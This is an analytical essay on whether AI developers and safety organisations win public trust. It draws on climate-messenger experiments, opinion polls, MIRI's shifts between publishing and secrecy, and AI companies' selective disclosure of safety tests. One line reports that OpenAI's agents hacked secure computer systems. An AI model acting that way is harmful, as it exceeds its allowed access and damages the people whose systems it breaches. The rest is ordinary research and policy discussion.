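*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) tested whether a researcher's conduct also reduces support for the policies he recommends. In May 2017, 3,646 Americans read about a distinguished researcher who gave a talk recommending one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone in the audience asked about his home, he described either a modest one with efficient appliances or a large one with a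 high energy bill. His credibility averaged +0.51 when he described the modest home and +0.07 when he described the large one.

Part of this difference comes from how the psychologists measured credibility. They combined answers to six statements, one of which was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice. Anyone who had just read about his wasteful home would naturally disagree with that statement. If participants moved from "agree" to "disagree" on it and answered the other five the same way, the score would fall by 0.17, more than a third of the difference.

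The researcher's wasteful home reduced support for his policies much less than it reduced his credibility. Support for five of the six policies fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Support for renewable energy, the most popular policy, fell by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. His credibility fell by about a fifth of the scale's range, while support for most of the policies fell by about a twentieth. If AI is similar, building it could badly damage a speaker's reputation but have only a small effect on support for the speaker's proposals.

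Attari and colleagues also found that participants who thought the researcher more credible were much more willing to support his policy and to save energy themselves. But this is a correlation, and people who already favoured a carbon tax may have been more inclined to trust a researcher who recommended one. The sample was also younger, better educated and more liberal than the country as a whole.

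A second experiment, run in March 2016 with 1,772 people, tested whether a researcher could regain credibility by changing his habits. Participants learned that he had never changed them, had changed them somewhat, or had changed them completely. They judged researchers who had changed by their current behavior. One who had only fitted efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat and one who had moved to a smaller house and installed solar panels were both about as credible as a researcher who had always had a small footprint.

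This is encouraging for former builders such as Geoffrey Hinton, and for MIRI, which no longer plans to build AI. It might also encourage a company that makes small changes, such as Anthropic's six-week delay in training a model. But the researcher in the experiment was using less energy than before, whereas Anthropic's models are still becoming more capable. Anthropic may be more like a researcher who keeps flying and buys carbon offsets. Inverse's *There Are Two Kinds of Climate Change Hypocrisy That Need to Stop* reports that in the 2016 research, offsets reduced the loss of trust but did not eliminate it. A developer that pays for safety research to make up for its capability research might get a similar reception.

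The comparison between climate researchers and AI developers fails in several ways:

- One researcher's electricity bill makes no measurable difference to the climate, while Anthropic is one of a handful of companies at the frontier of AI. Listeners could reasonably judge it more harshly.
- The researcher asked his audience to make sacrifices that he wasn't making. Anthropic doesn't ask the public to give anything up, so it may cause less resentment.
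- Wasting energy at home teaches nobody about the climate, but building AI does teach people about AI.
- The researcher's habits are no evidence about how dangerous climate change is. A developer's habits are evidence about the danger of AI, because careless developers make a catastrophe more likely. Distrust of Anthropic could therefore make a listener more worried.

In Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, Attari wrote that she would still take advice from an overweight doctor, or from a smoker who told her to quit, because she doesn't know what constraints they are under. A smoker may even understand the habit better than someone who has never smoked. A closer comparison to Amodei would be an oil executive who warned about climate change, since he would know the business, profit from it and be adding to the problem on a large scale.

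### Trust in AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. It used nationally representative surveys run by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The survey on climate scientists had 1,538 respondents in November 2023. The surveys on the other two groups had 1,555 respondents in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable, and uses the 2025 figures for AI scientists and scientists in general.

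| Quality rated | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their field | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.90 | 2.96 |

Respondents were fairly confident in AI scientists' competence. They rated AI scientists 0.26 points below scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points below on trustworthiness. Most Americans therefore don't seem to regard AI researchers as cranks. They have more doubts about the researchers' motives and values, although the trustworthiness rating of 2.97 is almost exactly neutral.

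AI scientists got their worst rating on unintended consequences. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar worry. In October 2025, 69.5% of 2,519 Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. People who give such answers may still accept the warnings about AI. Someone who believed Hinton's warning about extinction would have good reason to rate AI scientists badly on unintended consequences.

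The Annenberg surveys didn't separate university researchers from company employees, so they can't show how much of the distrust comes from building AI for profit. They do suggest that trust in the speaker matters less for AI than for climate change. Walter and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether respondents supported federal funding for each kind of research. Credibility had a weight of 0.33 for climate science and 0.16 for AI in 2025. For AI, views of its benefits had about twice the weight of credibility. Funding research is different from regulating it, but this is a reason to adjust the results of the climate experiments before applying them to AI.

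Political views also influenced opinions of AI scientists much less than opinions of climate scientists. Liberals and conservatives differed by 1.32 points in their overall rating of climate scientists and by only 0.28 points for AI scientists in 2025. An AI scientist probably had a better chance than a climate scientist of being listened to by both sides, at least until the arguments of 2026.

### Trust in AI companies

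The companies do worse than the scientists. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 American adults on 19–23 March 2026 (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2026). Only 5% thought the organisations leading the development of AI represented their interests, and 47% said they did not (The Decoder, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*). In the same poll, 76% said companies were not transparent enough about their use of AI (HotHardware, *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*). That question covered businesses that use AI as well as those that build it.

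In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News and YouGov (CBS News, 2026), large majorities said AI companies encourage people to use AI because the companies want more power for themselves and want to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said the companies also want to advance science and medicine and make everyday tasks easier. The question was about why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it, but someone who believes a company wants power could easily interpret its warnings the same way.

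Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a poll that compared companies and executives by name. The polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters on 2–4 May. Veleonis is a consultancy that advises leaders on technology and public opinion, so it has a commercial reason to publicise a lack of trust. When asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters chose none or were unsure. Google came first with 10%.

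Amodei's net rating, the share of voters who viewed him favourably minus the share who didn't, was −33. Altman's was −51 and Mark Zuckerberg's was −66, while Satya Nadella of Microsoft was close to even at −3. Zuckerberg is not known for warning about extinction, so his lower rating suggests that warning about a product while building it isn't what voters dislike most. But Nadella isn't known for such warnings either, and he did much better than Amodei. Zuckerberg's rating probably has a lot to do with Facebook, and many voters may have had only a vague idea of who Amodei was.

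The company ratings suggest that voters don't dislike a firm simply for building AI. Voters viewed Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple favourably, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Musk's X and xAI unfavourably. Google builds some of the most advanced models, but most people know it for its search engine, which gives it goodwill that a company known mainly for AI doesn't have.

Distrust has remained high since September's calls to slow down. Johnson (2026) wrote in an October opinion piece, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, that most American voters did not trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests. Opinions of AI itself were more favourable. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42%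 and 51% a month earlier. People were hearing plenty of other news about AI, so the change can't be credited to the executives' warnings, but there is no sign here that the warnings made AI less popular.

Many people who distrust the companies must also share at least some of their fears. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Bull (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll the same month, 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which OpenAI's agents had already done in July.

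The 33% figure shows that low trust in AI companies can coexist with a widespread belief in the danger. Some people may believe in the danger because they think the companies are reckless. The figure doesn't show that the warnings worked, because pollsters would need to know what the same people thought beforehand. Opinion on the danger may be becoming partisan, since 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

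### Why people reject the warning

If people reject the warning because they distrust the builders, one would expect some of them to say so. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with that year's one-sentence statement on extinction, which the heads of the leading developers had signed. The researchers read the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed and sorted them by theme. An answer could fit more than one:

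- Other problems matter more (36%).
- AI will not cause extinction (23.4%).
- AI is not a threat yet (21.6%).
- People will keep AI under control (8.8%).
- AI has benefits (8.8%).
- AI is not capable of causing such harm (5%).
- The idea is science fiction (2.9%).

Distrust of the signatories isn't among the themes. The researchers listed even an objection that only two people raised, that AI has no physical body, so they would probably have mentioned complaints about the signatories if several people had made them. Few respondents dismissed the danger as fantasy (2.9% of 342, or about ten people). This counts against the theory that advocates fail to persuade the public mainly because they look like cranks or salesmen.

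Many survey respondents may not have known who signed the sentence they were judging. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people often can't identify the real reasons for their opinions. Someone who had heard that AI companies exaggerate might have given "not yet" or "other problems" as their reason. The sample was not representative, and Anthropic was much smaller and less famous in 2023 than it is today.

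The content of the warning may also put people off. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggested that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Advocates who don't build AI would face the same problems. However, the study was about mobilising people, and someone can believe in a danger without wanting to campaign about it.

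### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these AI studies varied whether the person giving the warning builds AI, and if anyone has published such an experiment, it is not well known. A researcher at Rethink Priorities said in 2023 that testing people's reactions to different messengers would be "relatively straightforward".

The experimenters could write one warning about extinction and randomly assign people to read it from one of four invented speakers. A fifth group would read something unrelated:

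- a professor who has never worked for an AI company
- a researcher at a company that builds advanced AI
- the head of that company, who owns shares in it
- a researcher who has resigned from that company
- no warning, for comparison

Everyone would then estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction and say whether they support specific laws. Those who had read the warning would also separately rate the speaker's competence, sincerity and independence. The experimenters could ask about extinction again a month later, because people may remember a warning after they have forgotten who gave it.

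The group that read no warning is needed to test Jonah Sinick's claim that an advocate who isn't credible can leave people less worried than they were before. The company head's warning could persuade fewer people than the professor's and still do some good. It would have backfired if the people who read it ended up less worried than those who read no warning.

Some participants should read versions in which the speakers have the same qualifications. Otherwise, the experimenters couldn't tell distrust of the company from respect for the professor's title. But equal qualifications would hide the expertise that building AI is supposed to provide, so other participants should read versions that leave qualifications out and judge for themselves whether building AI makes someone better informed.

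Some of the company head's readers could also see him admit that his company is adding to the danger, which Jordan's research suggests would help him. Others could see him argue that less careful people would build the technology anyway, which the research on moral nuance suggests might hurt him.

The experiment would need a large sample. The climate study had about 300 people in each group, enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. To have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size, the experiment would need nearly 1,200 people per group, or almost 6,000 for the five basic groups. A separate test should name Anthropic and Amodei, because people who already have an opinion of them may react differently than they would to an invented company.

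## Whether publishing research won trust for MIRI

For about five years MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, tried to earn trust by publishing partial results, which are technical findings that fall short of its goal but let outsiders judge its work. It had published few of these before 2013, and in 2018 it went back to keeping most of its research private. Its largest funder wrote an assessment of the work.

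### Why it published so little

In March 2011, before he worked for the institute, Luke Muehlhauser wrote a post urging it to publish in mainstream journals. He expected that publishing would make it look more credible in general and lead some donors to take it more seriously. He also thought it would spend less time answering the same questions, and that other researchers would understand the problems well enough to help. In April he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, talked to the staff, and wrote another post giving reasons not to publish in journals.

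By the end of the year he was executive director, and he gave his reasons for changing his mind in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. Yudkowsky's blog posts and the drafts on Nick Bostrom's website had more readers than journals did. Most of the work on an article was the dozens of hours of tweaking after the main ideas were written up. Reviewers disliked anything that sounded weird. Publication took four months to two years, which suited academics seeking tenure but was too slow for people trying to prevent extinction.

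Muehlhauser preferred the example of the Polymath Project. In 2009 the mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog, and after 37 days and 800 comments from 27 people, Gowers announced that they had solved it. Muehlhauser thought the institute's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was advancing in the same way on Less Wrong.

He also wanted to keep some knowledge secret. He said that nobody would want a scientist to publish instructions for making a deadly airborne virus, and that a textbook on Friendly AI likewise shouldn't explain how to build a dangerous AI.

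The Polymath Project is a poor model for a group that needs to prove itself. Gowers and Terence Tao, who joined in, had both won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, so mathematicians already had a reason to read their comments. A group without such a reputation has to persuade busy people to look at its work, and many of them use peer review to decide what to read.

Much of the work was also unavailable in any form, which slow journals don't explain. Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", because the institute had done the thinking but lacked people to write it up. When Karnofsky asked in 2012 for achievements that outsiders could recognise, he was asking for some way to check whether the thinking was any good.

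### The meeting of October 2013

MIRI made technical research its main work in 2013. On 27 October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed its strategy with Karnofsky and two Stanford scientists: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript.

Yudkowsky's reason for the change was that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Muehlhauser had several other reasons. Academics paid much more attention to technical research than to research on strategy. Technical problems also attracted more capable people, and he hoped to get them thinking about strategy as well. He thought some strategic questions could only be answered by trying to design a Friendly AI. Other groups had also taken over much of MIRI's earlier work on strategy and rationality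 training.

The guests doubted that MIRI was trying to win over the right academics. Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI. He thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and that it needed to become an academic field, like string theory.

Yudkowsky expected little from academics. He had noticed that people who invented theories of Friendly AI didn't ask, as a computer security expert would, how their theories could fail. Karnofsky replied that people say foolish things about any subject they have only considered casually. Amodei asked for an example from outside Friendly AI in which Yudkowsky had shown this skill and others hadn't, and Yudkowsky didn't give one. A strong result in an established field would have been a good answer.

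They also disagreed about how to interest academics in a problem. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough. Yudkowsky believed MIRI had to do 50% to 80% of the work itself, by turning a vague worry into a precise question. His example was the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of getting a program that relies on formal proof to trust a successor that uses the same rules of proof. He didn't think it was a big obstacle to building AI, but had publicised it because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on". Steinhardt had heard him say so several times but still thought he meant it was a small obstacle that any AI project would have to overcome.

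This misunderstanding shows a weakness in using partial results to win trust. MIRI published the problems it could state precisely, which were not always the ones it thought most important, and outsiders could judge MIRI only by the problems they saw.

Muehlhauser thought the more serious disagreement was about secrecy. He said people could use knowledge of Friendly AI to build an ordinary AGI, and "somebody will do that". Yudkowsky estimated that 10% of the work on a Friendly AI concerned its goals and 90% was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. If he was right, most of the research that would impress AI developers would also help them. Karnofsky expected people to be careful once they recognised a technology as dangerous, and suggested looking at how earlier dangerous technologies had turned out.

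Both sides misjudged some things about the technology. Yudkowsky said that neural networks had "lost, right?", and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". They are now the basis of every leading AI system. But according to the summary of disagreements that MIRI published with the transcript, Steinhardt and Amodei thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the inner workings of an AI that answers questions. Researchers still find this very hard with large language models.

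In a second conversation, which MIRI (2014) also published, Steinhardt advised Muehlhauser to change how MIRI presented itself. He suggested starting with the harm that badly engineered systems already do and people's growing reliance on them, because people can care about that without believing in self-improving superintelligence. Muehlhauser had drafted something similar. But he had found that people who treated MIRI's problems as logic puzzles could work on them all day without producing anything useful for Friendly AI. Steinhardt also couldn't tell him how to convince AI researchers that decision theory was relevant, because he didn't think it was. Better presentation might have gotten AI researchers to listen to MIRI, but it would not have resolved the disagreement over decision theory.

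### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result from these years concerns how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory helps little, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would have to give every provable statement a probability of 100%, even if the proof would take a thousand years to find.

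*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities over time. One such statement is the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.

The algorithm works like a market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, compares each statement to a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Traders can buy or sell shares at a price equal to the algorithm's probability, so 50 cents means 50%. The algorithm is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is "efficient" if a computer can work out each day's trades in polynomial time, which means the computing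 needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, such as its square or cube.

This rule forces the prices to become sensible. Suppose a computer can quickly list statements that are all true, although each takes a very long time to prove. If the algorithm kept pricing them at 50 cents, a trader could keep buying them forever and make 50 cents on each once it was proved. The prices of later statements on the list must therefore approach $1 before anyone has proved them.

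The rule also works for statements with no visible pattern. For example, about one in ten claims that a particular digit of pi is 7 should be true, even if the digits are too far along for anyone to calculate in the time available. If no efficient strategy can guess which digits are 7, the price must settle at about 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell every share and make an average of 5 cents on each.

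To prevent unlimited profits, the algorithm combines the trades of all efficient strategies into one giant trader, limiting how much each strategy can lose. It then chooses prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, 12.5 cents on the third, and so on. The giant trader can therefore never make more than $1 in total.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns patterns like those in both examples, and that it develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This is somewhat relevant to safety, because an AI that reasons about its own code will encounter many statements it has no time to prove.

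But the result is very far from a safe AI. A logical inductor has no goals and takes no actions, so the theorems don't address how to give a machine good goals. They guarantee good probabilities in the long run but not on any particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. In *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, acknowledged that machine learning researchers weren't using the result and said they weren't supposed to. He valued it because it provided a theory of how to assign such probabilities, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier.

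Mathematicians can check the proofs in "Logical Induction", so the paper is good evidence that MIRI's staff could do original mathematics, though it is little evidence that they could make a superhuman AI safe.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy's grants are the best available measure of how much trust MIRI's research won, because the funder twice explained why it chose the amount it did. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers.

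MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Paul Christiano) assess them, and commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member at Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans.

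Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce about as much as all five pieces together in one to three years. One paper, on a theorem-proving system that can reason about itself, did better; its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

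The advisers also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since advanced so quickly that this criticism looks stronger now than it did in 2016.

Two of the advisers, Amodei and Steinhardt, had argued with MIRI's leaders in 2013, and a third, Christiano, had worked with MIRI. Christiano had been thinking about these problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problems better than the others, but his history with MIRI might also have made him more sympathetic.

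MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was true, the bad reviews were little evidence against the research. But the prediction also meant that MIRI had tried to prove its competence in a way it expected to fail. MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable, though it pointed out that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction.

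The papers therefore hurt MIRI's chances of getting the larger grant. Open Philanthropy gave the smaller one mainly because it wasn't sure of its own assessment, few other people were working on the danger, and MIRI had spent a lot of time helping with the review.

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years and gave two main reasons. A machine learning researcher generally considered outstanding in the field had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

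After the review, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments. But it had become much more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

One enthusiastic review is weaker evidence than it may seem. If each expert has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre piece of research, a funder who asks ten experts has about a 65% chance of finding at least one who loves it. Open Philanthropy had previously failed to find anyone so eminent who was so excited about MIRI's research, and it didn't say how many people it asked about logical induction. But it was funding a long shot, where one excellent judge who sees promise may matter more than the average opinion. It also said it wouldn't normally make such a grant because of one review.

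The review also suggests that publication did more for MIRI than a private demonstration. Logical induction was one of the five results in 2016, but MIRI hadn't written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it then, after seeing a presentation. The outsider praised the work after MIRI had made it public.

### Keeping the research private

In November 2018, about a year after receiving the larger grant, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it decided to release them. It had started a research programme that used software experiments to look for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks through repeated small adjustments.

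Soares worried that nobody could tell in advance whether a discovery about safety would also make AI more capable. He thought MIRI should share its discoveries widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation and makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't make the computer faster. But they might instead be like probability theory, which was central to the invention of machine learning even though it can't classify a picture by itself. In that case, sharing them might speed up dangerous AI.

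He also said that MIRI's researchers thought more freely when they knew nobody would publish their ideas, because they no longer had to consider how each idea might be misused before pursuing it. He didn't think outsiders would miss much, since the work was too early to be useful to them.

MIRI had worried about logical induction in the same way. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering. An organisation with this fear can most safely publish research that has no obvious use for building AI, but such research is unlikely to impress AI developers. The organisation can show more useful results to a few people it trusts, but they can vouch for it only to people who trust them.

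Soares acknowledged that privacy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers and get useful criticism from outside, and harder for donors to tell whether the work deserved their money. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial and said they were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 MIRI was less short of money, so it was in a better position to keep its work private.

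Supporters continued to back MIRI after it announced the policy. The fundraiser that began days later raised $946,981 from 345 donors, almost twice its first target but short of its second, $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). When Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on Less Wrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, one reader called the policy sensible for a group that cared only about research progress but very bad for outreach and for building a field.

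MIRI's 2017 fundraiser passed its third and final target, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). But cryptocurrency donations surged that year, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in 2018, so donors may have given less in 2018 because they had less to give.

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, didn't seem to mind the secrecy. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) announced in February 2019 that it would add $2,652,500 over two years to its 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had before. But it had known MIRI's staff for years by then, and a new donor would have had less to judge MIRI by.

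In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said MIRI was scaling back the work and looking for new approaches. Even so, MIRI had enough money to go without a fundraiser that winter, according to *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* (2020).

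This admission is evidence of MIRI's honesty, because outsiders couldn't easily have discovered the failure themselves. But it also shows why they had wanted research they could check. Donors had paid for two years of research that they couldn't inspect, and it hadn't worked. If MIRI had published it, outside critics might have found the problems sooner, though the research might still have failed.

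A Less Wrong user who asked Muehlhauser in 2011 about the institute's lack of rigour had hoped to see a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years. MIRI turned from technical research to advocacy in 2024, two years before those 15 years were up.

### What else changed

MIRI's reputation improved between 2012 and 2017, but its papers were only one possible cause. In 2014, a university press published *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Bostrom gave much the same warning as MIRI. In 2015, MIRI helped the Future of Life Institute organise a conference in Puerto Rico that brought the danger to mainstream attention, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Soares replaced Muehlhauser as MIRI's executive director the same year. The Future of Life Institute also began distributing Elon Musk's $10 million for safety research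 that year, and planned to award about $6 million in the first round, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Meanwhile, rapid progress in deep learning was making powerful AI seem less fanciful.

All this would probably have made donors more receptive even if MIRI had published no mathematics. Soares thought machine learning scientists had begun to take the danger seriously only once the main people warning about it could explain it without talking nonsense, and he gave Bostrom's book as an example of a clear explanation. This suggests a good account of the danger can win more trust than a theorem, at least among people who haven't yet accepted there is a problem.

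The change between Open Philanthropy's first two grants is better evidence for the value of publishing, because the same funder assessed the same organisation only a year apart, when Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference were no longer new. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that there was a strong chance it would renew the first grant. If it would otherwise have renewed at $500,000 a year, the favourable review and its reduced concern about seeming to endorse MIRI together added $750,000 a year. It didn't say how much each contributed.

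Logical induction may have done little for MIRI's reputation among AI researchers generally. The reviewer who praised it was already interested in AI safety. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. This supports what Jonah Sinick claimed in 2010, and Open Philanthropy had consulted many more experts than he had.

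Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for helping to publicise and clarify the alignment problem. MIRI had been writing about the problem in depth since 2001, twelve years before it made technical research its main focus.

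## Whether disclosure wins trust for AI companies

MIRI gained some trust from a theorem because any competent mathematician could check it. AI companies publish far more than MIRI did, including system cards, risk reports and accounts of what went wrong in their tests. But outsiders can rarely check these documents against the models and records they describe, and the company decides what to leave out.

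Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests on a model and publishes the 12 that went well. Everything it publishes may be true, but a reader who takes the 12 as typical will think the model is safer than it is. A reader can correct for this selective disclosure only by learning that the company ran 20 tests.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that under some conditions selective disclosure shouldn't work. Imagine that every AI company has a safety score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. A company can prove its score or keep quiet, but it can't lie. If listeners assume that a silent company has the average score of 50, every company above 50 will publish. The companies that are still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This repeats until every company above 0 has published, so listeners should assume that a silent company has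 a score of 0.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if listeners don't know whether a company has a score. Suppose half the companies never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. A silent company may be hiding a bad result or may have no result at all. Listeners should then guess that a silent company would score about 41, so any company with a lower score does better by keeping quiet. If only one company in ten had skipped the test, the figure would be about 24. A company therefore finds it harder to hide a bad result once listeners know it ran the test.

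AI companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold information, since details about a model can help attackers or competitors. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said Anthropic had cut material from METR's November report both because it was commercially sensitive and because it might help others go faster. Readers can't tell which reason applied to a given redaction.

In practice people are also not suspicious enough when others withhold information. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin let one player see a number and choose whether to reveal it to another. Players who weren't shown the number overestimated it on average, even though they knew the other player had seen it.

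### An experiment on trust in AI companies

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) tested which qualities make people trust an AI company. In February 2024 the researchers recruited 702 people in Singapore through Telegram groups, and 600 of them completed the experiment. Each participant graded 40 descriptions of imaginary companies, and the researchers discarded the first 13 grades as practice. The descriptions varied five qualities, each with three levels. The table shows how many points each level added to a company's grade, compared with the lowest level of the same quality.

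| Quality | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how its AI works | Selective explanations: +1.82 × about half, or +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Considers society | Foresees benefits but ignores customers' feedback: +0.69 | Foresees benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
| Follows outside standards | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
| Training data | Large public collection: +0.43 | Small collection made for the task: +0.02 |
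| Copes with complex environments | Some: +0.12 | Many: +0.14 |

A company at the lowest level of every quality had a predicted grade of about 2.9, so the gain from full explanations was large. Selective explanations raised the grade almost half as much. Participants apparently didn't ask why a company would explain only part of its technology, or didn't hold it against the company. Prissé and colleagues also pointed out that nothing in the descriptions suggested participants would understand the explanations. Participants seem to have been reassured simply because a company explained itself.

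That is encouraging for a company that publishes system cards few people read, but the experiment left out the difficult parts of real disclosure. Participants never read an explanation, and none of the imaginary companies had bad news to report. The descriptions also repeated the same five qualities, which may have drawn attention to transparency. The sample probably had a higher share of students than the general population.

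### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of writing in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI published a paper, samples of the model's writing and a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them for fake news, spam and impersonation. It explained how it had chosen the samples, and disclosed that the best-known one, a news story about unicorns that spoke English, was the best of ten attempts.

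Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Many researchers were unimpressed. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its model and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, then the full model in November. It said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

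Outsiders could check OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 within nine months, and over that period they looked exaggerated. This doesn't show that OpenAI had wanted publicity, since a cautious company would also have released the model after seeing little misuse. But anyone who remembered GPT-2 had a reason to be sceptical the next time a developer called a model too dangerous to release. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time of GPT-2.

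### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, Amodei's company, made a similar decision in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a limited set of partners to use in defending computer systems. Some people saw this as caution, while others saw it as publicity, reasoning that a model too dangerous to sell makes the company's other models sound impressive.

In the reply to Nathan Calvin that thezvi reprinted, Amodei later argued that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational" and that the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. He admitted that the company could have handled the programme better. Outsiders can't verify the cost of the delay, because they don't know how many more customers Anthropic had the computing power to serve.

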